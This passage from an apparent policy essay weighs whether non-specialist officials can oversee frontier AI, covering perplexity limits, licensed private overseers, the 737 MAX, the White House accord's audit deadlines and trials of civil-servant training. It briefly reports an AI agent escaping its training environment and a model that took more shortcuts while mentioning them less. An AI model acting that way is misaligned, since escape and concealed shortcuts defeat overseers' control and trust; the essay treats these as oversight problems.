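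A non-specialist can also see from the table that GPT-4.5 and o3 are in the wrong order, provided they know that a lower loss is supposed to mean a more capable model. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.90 at OpenAI would mean something different from a loss of 0.90 at Anthropic. Setting one limit for all companies would require them to measure loss on the same set of texts.

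She should also notice that both men work for companies the limit would bind, and that the capability scores come from one of those companies. That is a good reason to have someone else check the figures, though it doesn't make either man wrong.

### What would need a specialist

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI down, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for all leading models, two years under a limit would raise scores by about 14 points instead of 27.

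Ivanov is unsure that his result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a limit has forced them to concentrate on other kinds of training. The official could read this caveat but couldn't tell how much it matters, so a specialist would have to judge whether the result holds for those models.

Whether companies could cheat is another question for specialists. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be very capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An inspector would catch that trick at once, but only someone who has trained large models could say whether a company could find a subtler one, and whether an inspector with access to the company's records would notice.

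The official also cannot assume that Kaplan's alternatives would work better. The testing organisation METR reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Bommasani and colleagues' advice that governments should be able to replace a threshold's measure would apply to any of these alternatives.

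Suppose a British official must advise whether to propose a perplexity limit to the G20 in 2027. Her record might look like this. The answers and probabilities are invented, except for Ivanov's estimate.

> Should Britain ask the G20 to limit perplexity alone, in order to slow the growth of dangerous abilities? Specialists advise against it. They are 85 percent confident that models would keep improving at a third of the present pace or more. Their best estimate is about half the present pace, but it comes from downloadable models, and they would change their minds if unpublished results from leading developers showed little improvement at a fixed perplexity. A second team objects that half may be too low, because developers would put more effort into other training under a limit. It also points out that the specialists have not considered whether half the pace would give safety researchers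 enough time. The official decides to propose that developers report perplexity on a common set of texts, along with tests of their finished models, but not to propose a limit yet. At least three leading developers are 60 percent likely to have reported on the same texts by 1 December 2027, and the head of internal audit will check that month.

Specialists can estimate how much a limit on AI development would slow it down, but ministers have to decide whether the extra time is worth delaying medical advances and economic growth.

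### Licensing private overseers

If governments struggle to hire people who can answer such questions, they could let someone outside government do the checking. Supporters of private oversight often argue that government will never have enough experts, and the pay gap between government and AI companies is some evidence for this.

The policy researcher Ball (2025) makes a more careful case against a government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that experts are hard to hire, but thinks any overseer would have this problem, and notes that the British and American institutes have by most accounts recruited well. He objects mainly for four other reasons. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he expects overseers to need advanced AI themselves. Congress may underfund even work that both parties support, as it has with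 the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Companies may not trust a regulator with commercial secrets. And a single regulator would give every industry that AI threatens one place to lobby for delay.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection.

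That penalty gives developers a reason to avoid a careless overseer. But a commission might hesitate to use it, because there are so few frontier developers that it could expose half the industry to lawsuits for one company's fault. The commission would also have to judge whether each applicant was technically capable, whether its standards were demanding enough, and whether it had overlooked something serious. Ball's plan would therefore still require a great deal of technical judgement, though from fewer officials.

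Ball also recognises that the private bodies would recruit from the companies they oversee. He suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when supervisors understand too little of the work that has been delegated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of their companies' work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated about a third of the certification plans at first and 87 percent by late 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority.

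The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. It acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who acted for the FAA. In 2021 the inspector general described weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and in its supervision of Boeing. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted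 to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those FAA staff.

These findings don't prove that delegation itself was the mistake. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and should continue with improvements, and the FAA could hardly have inspected every part of every aircraft itself. Congress also kept delegation, but a law it passed that December gave the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act for it and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

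Ball's overseers would be more independent than Boeing's employees because they would not work for the developer, although the developer would still choose them. Their supervisors could easily repeat the FAA's other mistake, losing track of a system that changed after its first assessment. Ball says developers update their models almost weekly. A yearly audit might examine about one version in fifty. He hopes AI agents will monitor developers between audits, but the commission would then have to judge whether those agents are reliable.

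### The White House Accord's deadlines

The United States is about to try a looser form of private checking. The voluntary accord that developers signed with the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the president's AI task force. Stan lists five commitments, each of which leaves officials with something to judge.

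| Deadline | Commitment | What officials must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release or only comment on it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Whether the auditor may test models and tell the government about a bad result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Whether the planned controls would work on the company's newest models |
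| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the standards would have caught failures that have already happened |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises | What evidence the committee saw, and who chose it |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no standards to apply. The board committees are due to meet by the day the standards take effect, which is too early to learn whether the standards work. Because the companies have set no date for finishing the audits, as Stan notes, a company could meet every deadline before anyone had tested a model.

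The companies will set their own standards, so there may be six different ones. One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under that wording, a company that expects its agents to try every available route into a system could count almost nothing as a breach.

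An official without technical training can check whether a company's new standard is strong enough by asking how it would have applied to a known incident. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. If a company's standard would not have counted that escape as a failure, the standard is too weak. If the company says its controls would have prevented the escape, a specialist needs to check that claim.

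Auditors themselves want clearer rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors work for firms that sell such audits and could profit from stricter rules, but undercutting is a real danger when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside testers, who might otherwise keep quiet about a flaw for fear of being sued.

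Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, heads the personnel office that runs Tech Force, so he is well placed to find technologists who could read the audit reports. Before those reports arrive, the task force could write to all six companies to ask for the auditor's contract, the audit's end date, and the version of each model that the auditor will test. A generalist could write that letter, and a company's refusal to answer would be useful evidence.

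## Measuring whether training improves decisions

There appears to be no published study of whether AI training improves officials' decisions about frontier AI. Researchers working in Pakistan have come closest.

In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned elite officials to AI training to study the effects of knowing more about AI and being receptive to it. Receptiveness is more relevant to adopting AI than to overseeing it.

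Three years earlier, the same researchers had registered a related trial, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021). They planned to randomly assign 300 senior officials to a workshop on AI's benefits, a workshop on its dangers, or no training, and then look for effects on policy decisions in government records. The registration doesn't specify which decisions, and the registry lists no results. Judging by their descriptions, neither workshop would teach officials to tell a weak safety test from a strong one. Officials who had heard only about AI's benefits might accept a weak test, and those who had heard only about its dangers might reject a strong one.

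A larger Pakistani trial measured the quality of real decisions, but it taught officials to use AI. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with 1,559 trial judges. One group got an AI legal assistant and six 90-minute lectures on what it did well, where it failed and how to check its answers. A second group got the assistant and a general seminar on technology and law, and a third got only the seminar. An AI model compared rulings in pairs and rated the first group's better 59 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the third group. Two Pakistani lawyers validated the model's ratings, but it may still favour prose that another AI has polished.

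The trained judges also asked the assistant fewer broad legal questions, where it was more likely to invent an answer. Avoiding such questions is a form of technical judgement, though a doubtful citation is much easier to check than a developer's safety test.

### Causal inference in Pakistan

Better evidence comes from training in other subjects. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studies Pakistani officials who were taught causal inference, the methods for telling whether one thing caused another or merely accompanied it. The paper calls them deputy ministers, but they were career officials entering service through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. Pakistan's elite civil service has the same colonial origins as India's, so the results may apply particularly well to India.

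A lottery assigned each official either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to causal inference, or a self-help book, though officials could raise their chance of getting the one they preferred. Everyone wrote one essay summarising their book and another on how they would apply it at work, then watched lectures by its author and discussed it with others who had the same book. The academy counted the workshop towards graduation, and the best essays won prizes. Both groups did similar work, so extra effort or attention cannot easily explain a difference between them.

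Months later the researchers asked the officials to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a choice the government faced at the time. They then showed everyone the results of a randomised trial on deworming's long-term effects and asked again. The share who chose deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent among officials trained in causal inference, but did not rise in the other group.

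Only trained officials who had underestimated deworming changed their choice, which suggests that they responded to the new information. The researchers had also told everyone that computing was important for the modern economy, so officials who wanted to please them had a reason to choose the labs. Training also led officials to offer about four times as much public money for randomised trials and half as much for studies that showed only a correlation. Four to six months after the workshop, trained officials scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own examinations.

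Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) later reported on the officials' real work in a presentation with the same title. A year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations on renovating schools and orphanages, where they had seen no trial evidence, did not change. This is evidence at Kirkpatrick's behaviour level, which very few studies of officials provide.

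The 2021 paper reports dropout inconsistently, as essentially zero in one place and roughly ten percent in another. The later count of 190 participants out of 213 fits the second figure. The researchers registered their hypothesis about deworming in December 2022, more than a year after they had reported a result on it, so the registration does not show that they chose the outcome in advance.

Choosing deworming also may not have been the better decision, since economists and medical researchers have argued for years about how much mass deworming helps. The trial shows that officials who learned to trust randomised trials followed one when they saw it, but they might have followed a badly run trial just as readily.

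To test this more directly, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered a plan for a second experiment, which would assign 300 Pakistani tax officers to the causal inference course or an unrelated one. Half the officers, chosen at random, would receive a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. The other half would receive a study showing only a correlation. If the course teaches officers to judge evidence, it should make them send more letters after reading about the trial but not after reading about the correlation. The researchers also planned to measure the tax collected, which would be evidence at the results level.

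In January 2023 the researchers had data on 230 officers, 115 in each group, but had not finished the analysis. The registry still shows no results, and no later analysis appears to have been published. This experiment matters more for AI oversight than the other one, because officials reading a developer's report need to distinguish strong evidence from weak evidence for the same conclusion.

### People who did not finish

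An online course in Latin America produced one of the largest effects in this field. Márquez and Scartascini (2026), in *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, studied an Inter-American Development Bank course on behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from strict rationality. They randomly assigned participants to take a short test either before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about 1.3 more correct answers out of six.

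That figure covers only the 202 people who finished the course, out of 1,410 who registered and 399 who began. The comparison is reasonably fair because it includes early test scores only from people who went on to finish, so both groups were similarly persistent. But it does not show what a government would gain by enrolling everyone. If those who did not finish learned nothing, the average gain would be about 0.44 SD among people who began and 0.12 SD among everyone who registered. Participants with more than 15 years of experience were less likely to finish, which is a problem for teaching senior officials this way.

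Participants improved most, by 54 percentage points, on a question about whether staff work harder to earn a bonus or to avoid losing one they already have. The question drew on loss aversion, a central idea of the course. Participants also improved by about 20 points on two puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. But on a question that required them to compare a certain outcome with a gamble, the share who answered correctly fell from 55 to about 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

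The question compared a programme that was certain to save 200 lives with one that had a 40 percent chance of saving 1,000, or 400 on average. An official who can't do this calculation will also struggle with the rule of three. A course on AI oversight would have to teach such calculations directly, since participants didn't pick them up from lessons on related subjects.

The earlier, larger round had similar results. *Debiasing policymakers* (Rojas and Scartascini, 2025) reports a gain of 0.6 SD among the 5,664 people who finished, out of 25,189 who registered, and again no improvement on the gamble. A summary for governments, *How Can Behavioral Economics Training Improve Policymakers' Decisions?* (Rojas Méndez and Scartascini, 2025), recommends investing in similar courses. It mentions the roughly 25,000 enrolments but omits that fewer than a quarter of those people finished.

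Both rounds tested people as soon as they finished the course, so neither shows whether they remembered the material a year later or used it at work.

### Analysts, inspectors and junior officials

The UK government ran a trial of its Evaluation Academy, a five-day course that prepares analysts to teach their colleagues how to study whether policies work. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports that the organisers randomly assigned 118 analysts to train in July 2025 or join a waiting list for November. Of these, 114 answered the final survey.

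| Outcome | Effect of training | In SD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching these methods | 0.84 points on a five-point scale | 0.92 |
| Colleagues they could ask for advice | 8 more people | 1.25 |
| Knowledge of the methods | 3 percentage points | 0.22, not statistically significant |

Confidence rose about four times as much as knowledge. This was partly by design, since participants already knew the subject fairly well and spent the second week practising how to teach it. The trial may also have understated what they learned, because the trained group took the final test under supervision, while the waiting-list group answered by email over the following weeks and could have looked things up.

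Even so, a survey that measured only confidence, like those used for most of the mass courses, would have made this course seem very successful at teaching the methods.

*Regulators and Reform*, by Dunlop, Kamkhaji and Radaelli, studied British local government inspectors, who enforce rules on matters such as food safety and whose work is much closer to oversight. The inspectors had registered for one-day courses on a scheme that lets a business get its regulatory advice from a single local authority. The study compared 114 who had taken a course with 58 who were still waiting, using short case descriptions adapted from the training sessions. The two groups did about equally well on every case.

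Training seemed to affect some attitudes. For example, 45 percent of trained inspectors agreed that part of their job was to stop businesses doing more than the rules required, compared with 29 percent of those waiting for training. The researchers did not randomly assign inspectors to the two groups, and only 30 percent of registered inspectors answered the survey, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

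The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In one case, 50 percent of trained inspectors and 38 percent of untrained ones chose the correct answer. With groups of this size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. A one-day course on AI tests might work no better, but this study is weak evidence for that.

An official who learns to spot a problem must also be willing to tell her superiors. In Ghana, researchers tested a course that taught civil servants to break problems down, find simple solutions and raise them with colleagues. Some took it individually and others with their whole division. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual training made people more likely to raise and discuss new ideas 6 to 18 months later, and ultimately improved administrative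 processes and services.

Training whole divisions was less effective. An earlier version of the study, *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020), found that it had no effect. Divisions that trained together tended to propose expensive reforms of the whole civil service rather than small changes they could make themselves. Junior staff in Ghana had told the researchers that they felt unable to suggest new ideas, and training alongside their managers probably didn't make it easier.

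The Ghanaian course did not teach anyone to judge technical evidence, so we can learn little about that skill from its results. They do suggest that a ministry should let junior officials practise challenging a safety report without their own managers in the room.

### An hour of forecasting

A regulator's decision often contains a forecast, such as whether attackers will defeat a model's safeguards within three months. Forecasts are easier to score than most decisions because evaluators can eventually compare them with what happened.

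Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial within these tournaments in which randomly chosen volunteers took a course of less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for common errors of judgement.

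The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. A simple version is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

In each of four years, volunteers who had an hour of training scored 6 to 11 percent better than those who had none, a modest gain but an impressive one for so little training. For example, someone who is 70 percent sure of every forecast and right 70 percent of the time averages 0.21, where lower scores are better. A 10 percent improvement would bring her to 0.189, the score of someone who is about 75 percent sure and right about 75 percent of the time.

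These volunteers enjoyed forecasting, made many predictions and saw their scores. An official may make only three important decisions about AI in a year and move to another post before she sees the results. A ministry could still have her make monthly forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a developer will patch a reported flaw by a certain date.

Another short course improved people's answers to a case modelled on the Challenger launch. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained 290 graduate students to avoid looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe. Class schedules determined whether students had the training before or after working on the case, and none knew that the case was part of the study. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option, which people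 favour if they look only for confirming evidence. The participants were students rather than officials and were not randomly assigned, but the method would suit AI oversight well.

### When regulators know more

Trials can measure a course's effects over a few months. Longer records of real decisions may show whether expertise matters in regulation, but it is harder to establish cause from them than from trials. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, has published the argument that regulators who cannot check claims independently come to depend on the companies they oversee. This is plausible, but it does not establish how much expertise would be enough or whether a course could supply it.

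American antitrust cases are a close parallel because generalist judges have to weigh difficult economic evidence about a company's conduct. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) examined decisions from 1996 to 2006. Parties were less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken basic economics training, and more likely to appeal when a case involved complex economic evidence. However, judges who choose to take a course may already be better at economics, and an appeal does not prove that a judge made a mistake.

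More training doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studied American federal judges who attended a privately run economics course of about two weeks. Afterwards the judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. Whether these rulings were better depends partly on one's politics. A short course for officials can influence important decisions, so governments should be careful about letting AI companies, or campaigners against them, design one.

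Experience may also make decisions worse. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that experienced American patent examiners cited less earlier work and granted more patents than newer colleagues. They may have become better at recognising good applications, or less thorough. A study that counted only how often officials overseeing AI accepted a developer's claims could not distinguish between these explanations either.

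Factory inspections provide more encouraging evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers and found that teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations. So did auditors who had visited the factory before and those paid by the supplier. The study covered private auditors, not regulators, but the companies that signed the White House accord will also choose and pay their own auditors.

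### Which features go with larger effects

Few of these studies measured the same outcome, so ranking them by effect size would be misleading. They can still be compared on how the training worked.

| Training | Length | Graded or scored work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference, Pakistan | A book, two essays and a workshop | Essays, with prizes | Choice of the policy backed by a trial rose from 40% to 80% |
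| AI assistant, Pakistani judges | 9 hours | None reported | Trained judges' rulings rated better in 59% of comparisons |
| Behavioural economics, Latin America | 16–20 hours | Quizzes | 0.87 SD among finishers |
| Evaluation Academy, UK | 5 days | Practice teaching, no grades reported | Large rise in confidence, little in knowledge |
| Regulatory scheme, UK inspectors | 1 day | None reported | No detectable gain on cases |
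| Forecasting, American tournaments | Under 1 hour | Scores on real forecasts | 6–11% better accuracy |

Course length alone does not explain the pattern. The forecasting course took less than an hour and worked every year, while five days at the Evaluation Academy barely improved knowledge. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a longer or shorter version of the same course, which would be the proper test.

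Graded work looks more promising. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* reports that officials in Pakistan became 17 percentage points more likely to choose a randomised trial to assess a policy after they had read the book and written their essays. The gain rose to 22 points after the lectures and discussion, so most of it came before anyone watched a lecture. The lectures might have done more if they had come first, but a ministry with little money should probably pay for essay marking before video lectures.

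The gains are usually largest on tasks close to what people practised. Latin American participants improved most on ideas from their course, and British analysts became more confident at the teaching they had rehearsed. British inspectors, however, did not improve much, even though the cases in their survey resembled those in their training. They may already have understood the scheme too well to gain much from training, whereas most generalists who move into AI policy will have much more to learn.

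A course on AI oversight should therefore mark officials on advice they write about realistic safety reports. The evidence for this comes from comparisons between very different groups, so the approach is worth testing in a trial but is not yet established.

### The missing study

A government could test whether such a course works by asking officials what they would advise in past cases whose outcomes are known. Each case file would contain only what an official could have known on a given date, such as a developer's test report and a note from specialists.

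The specialist institutes have suitable material because they know which models they broke after a company had tested them, and which they could not break. Google's training run, in which the model took more shortcuts but mentioned them less, would make a good file if the researchers changed the names and numbers.

The study could work like this:

1. Researchers prepare about 40 files. Half contain a flaw serious enough to reverse the decision, and half are sound.
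2. They recruit officials who hold oversight posts or will soon move into one, and draw lots within each country to decide who trains first.
3. The early group takes the course on overseeing AI. The late group spends the same number of hours on a course about using AI at work.
4. Under supervision and without a chatbot, everyone judges ten files drawn at random from the 40.
5. Two specialists mark each answer without knowing who wrote it or which course the writer took.
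6. Six months later, everyone judges ten new files. The late group then takes the oversight course.

Giving the late group a course on using AI makes the study more informative than a comparison with no training. If the late group did as well as the early one, that would suggest governments could rely on the courses they already run. If it did worse, governments would know they need a separate course on oversight.

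Staggering the training also makes the study easier to justify, because everyone eventually gets the oversight course. *Evaluating Management and Leadership Training Effectiveness through Workforce Records*, Schuster's guide for the British civil service, calls randomly assigning people to start early or late the gold standard.

The files should vary, because training may help with one type and not another. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), human evaluators scored the work of participants with and without generative AI. The participants who had it gave answers that were 17 percent better on a task about documents but 12 percent worse on one about data. Testing only one of those tasks would have led researchers to a misleading conclusion.

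Half the files must be sound, because if eight of ten were flawed, an official who rejected them all would score 80 percent. The researchers should also report separately how often officials caught a flaw and how often they rejected sound evidence, since a course could help officials catch more flaws just by making them more suspicious of everything.

### How many officials it needs

Suppose untrained officials judge 60 percent of files correctly and the course raises this to 75 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, called 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing one where none exists. If each official judges one file, the number needed in each group is roughly:

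*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.75, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of error. The required sample size is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150 officials in each group. Most countries could not find that many officials in posts like these.

The study needs fewer officials if each one judges more files, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who gets one file right is more likely to get the next one right. If each official judges *k* files and the correlation between two of a person's answers is *r*, the researchers multiply the number of officials they would need with one file each by [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*. With ten files and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.28, and the study needs about 42 officials per group.

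| Files per official | Officials per group if the correlation is 0.2 | If it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 54 | 78 |
| 10 | 42 | 69 |
| 20 | 36 | 65 |

If the correlation is 0.2, increasing the number of files per official from one to ten reduces the number of officials needed in each group by over a hundred, but going from ten to twenty reduces it by only six more. Nobody knows the correlation for AI safety reports, so a pilot should estimate it first.

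Two groups of 42 would require 84 officials, or 21 from each of the four countries. Britain could not easily run the study alone if only 50 of its officials did this work, because with 25 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a rise from 60 percent to at least about 79 percent. They could reduce the numbers needed by testing everyone beforehand and adjusting for the scores. If those scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the final scores, about 32 officials per group would be enough.

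By the same standard, the 115-person trial of Britain's Digital Excellence Programme could reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 SD or more. A rise from 60 to 75 percent on a single file is about 0.32 SD, so a trial of that size would miss it more often than not. The same 115 people would have been enough to detect it if each had judged ten files, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different files.

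The workload is manageable. At 45 minutes a file, 84 officials would spend a total of 630 hours on one round of ten files. Marking would take 560 hours in total, with two markers each spending 20 minutes on every answer.

Studies that rely on personnel records need far more people. Schuster estimates that a study would have to follow about 1,000 trained managers and 1,000 similar untrained ones for two years to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on outcomes such as promotion or sick leave. No country has 1,000 officials overseeing frontier AI, and a promotion would not show that an official had read a safety report correctly.

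The study would still measure judgement in a test, which may differ from judgement at work. If officials agreed in advance, their ministry could add one invented safety report to their normal work during the following year. They would not know which file was being scored, as with the students who worked on the Challenger case. The ministry would have to intercept their advice on the invented report before it reached a minister or a company.

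### When the right answer is disputed

Specialists will disagree about some files. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether a model that failed a hacking test would have passed with better tools. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. How much risk to accept is the official's decision, so markers should score only how accurately she states the risk.

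For disputes about facts, researchers could ask seven specialists to judge each file before the study begins. The panel should include people who have never worked for a developer, since former colleagues may share blind spots. A file would count towards the main score only if at least six specialists agreed. Files that divided the panel could form a separate set. On these, officials would earn marks for noticing the disagreement and saying what evidence would settle it.

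The argument over limiting perplexity belongs in that second set. A marker could expect an official to notice that OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different texts, but could not fairly require her to side with either company.

Known outcomes help to settle disputes, but a badly tested model may, by luck, do no harm. Markers should therefore score an official's reasons before learning the outcome. Researchers could also ask her for a probability, such as the chance that outside testers will break the safeguards within 90 days, and give it a Brier score. One lucky release would have little effect on her average Brier score over ten files.

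### Files that go out of date

AI companies often release models faster than researchers can finish in-depth studies of them, METR (2026) warns in its account of a randomised trial. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether it could help a novice do real laboratory work. The trial tested this kind of help over the following summer. By then newer models had overtaken o3.

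A study of officials has an advantage here because it measures people's reasoning, which changes more slowly than the models do. But a file can still become outdated if its right answer depends on what models can do. In 2024 it may have been reasonable to accept that a model could not carry out a long cyberattack by itself. An official today would rightly doubt that claim, and could lose marks for applying more recent knowledge.

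Each file should therefore include its date and any background about the models of that time that the decision depends on. Researchers should also replace most of the files each year but reuse a few secret ones in every round, to compare one year's officials with the next. Suppose the average score falls from 75 to 65 percent. If scores on the reused files hold steady, the new files are probably harder. If those scores also fall, the new officials are probably weaker or the course has got worse.
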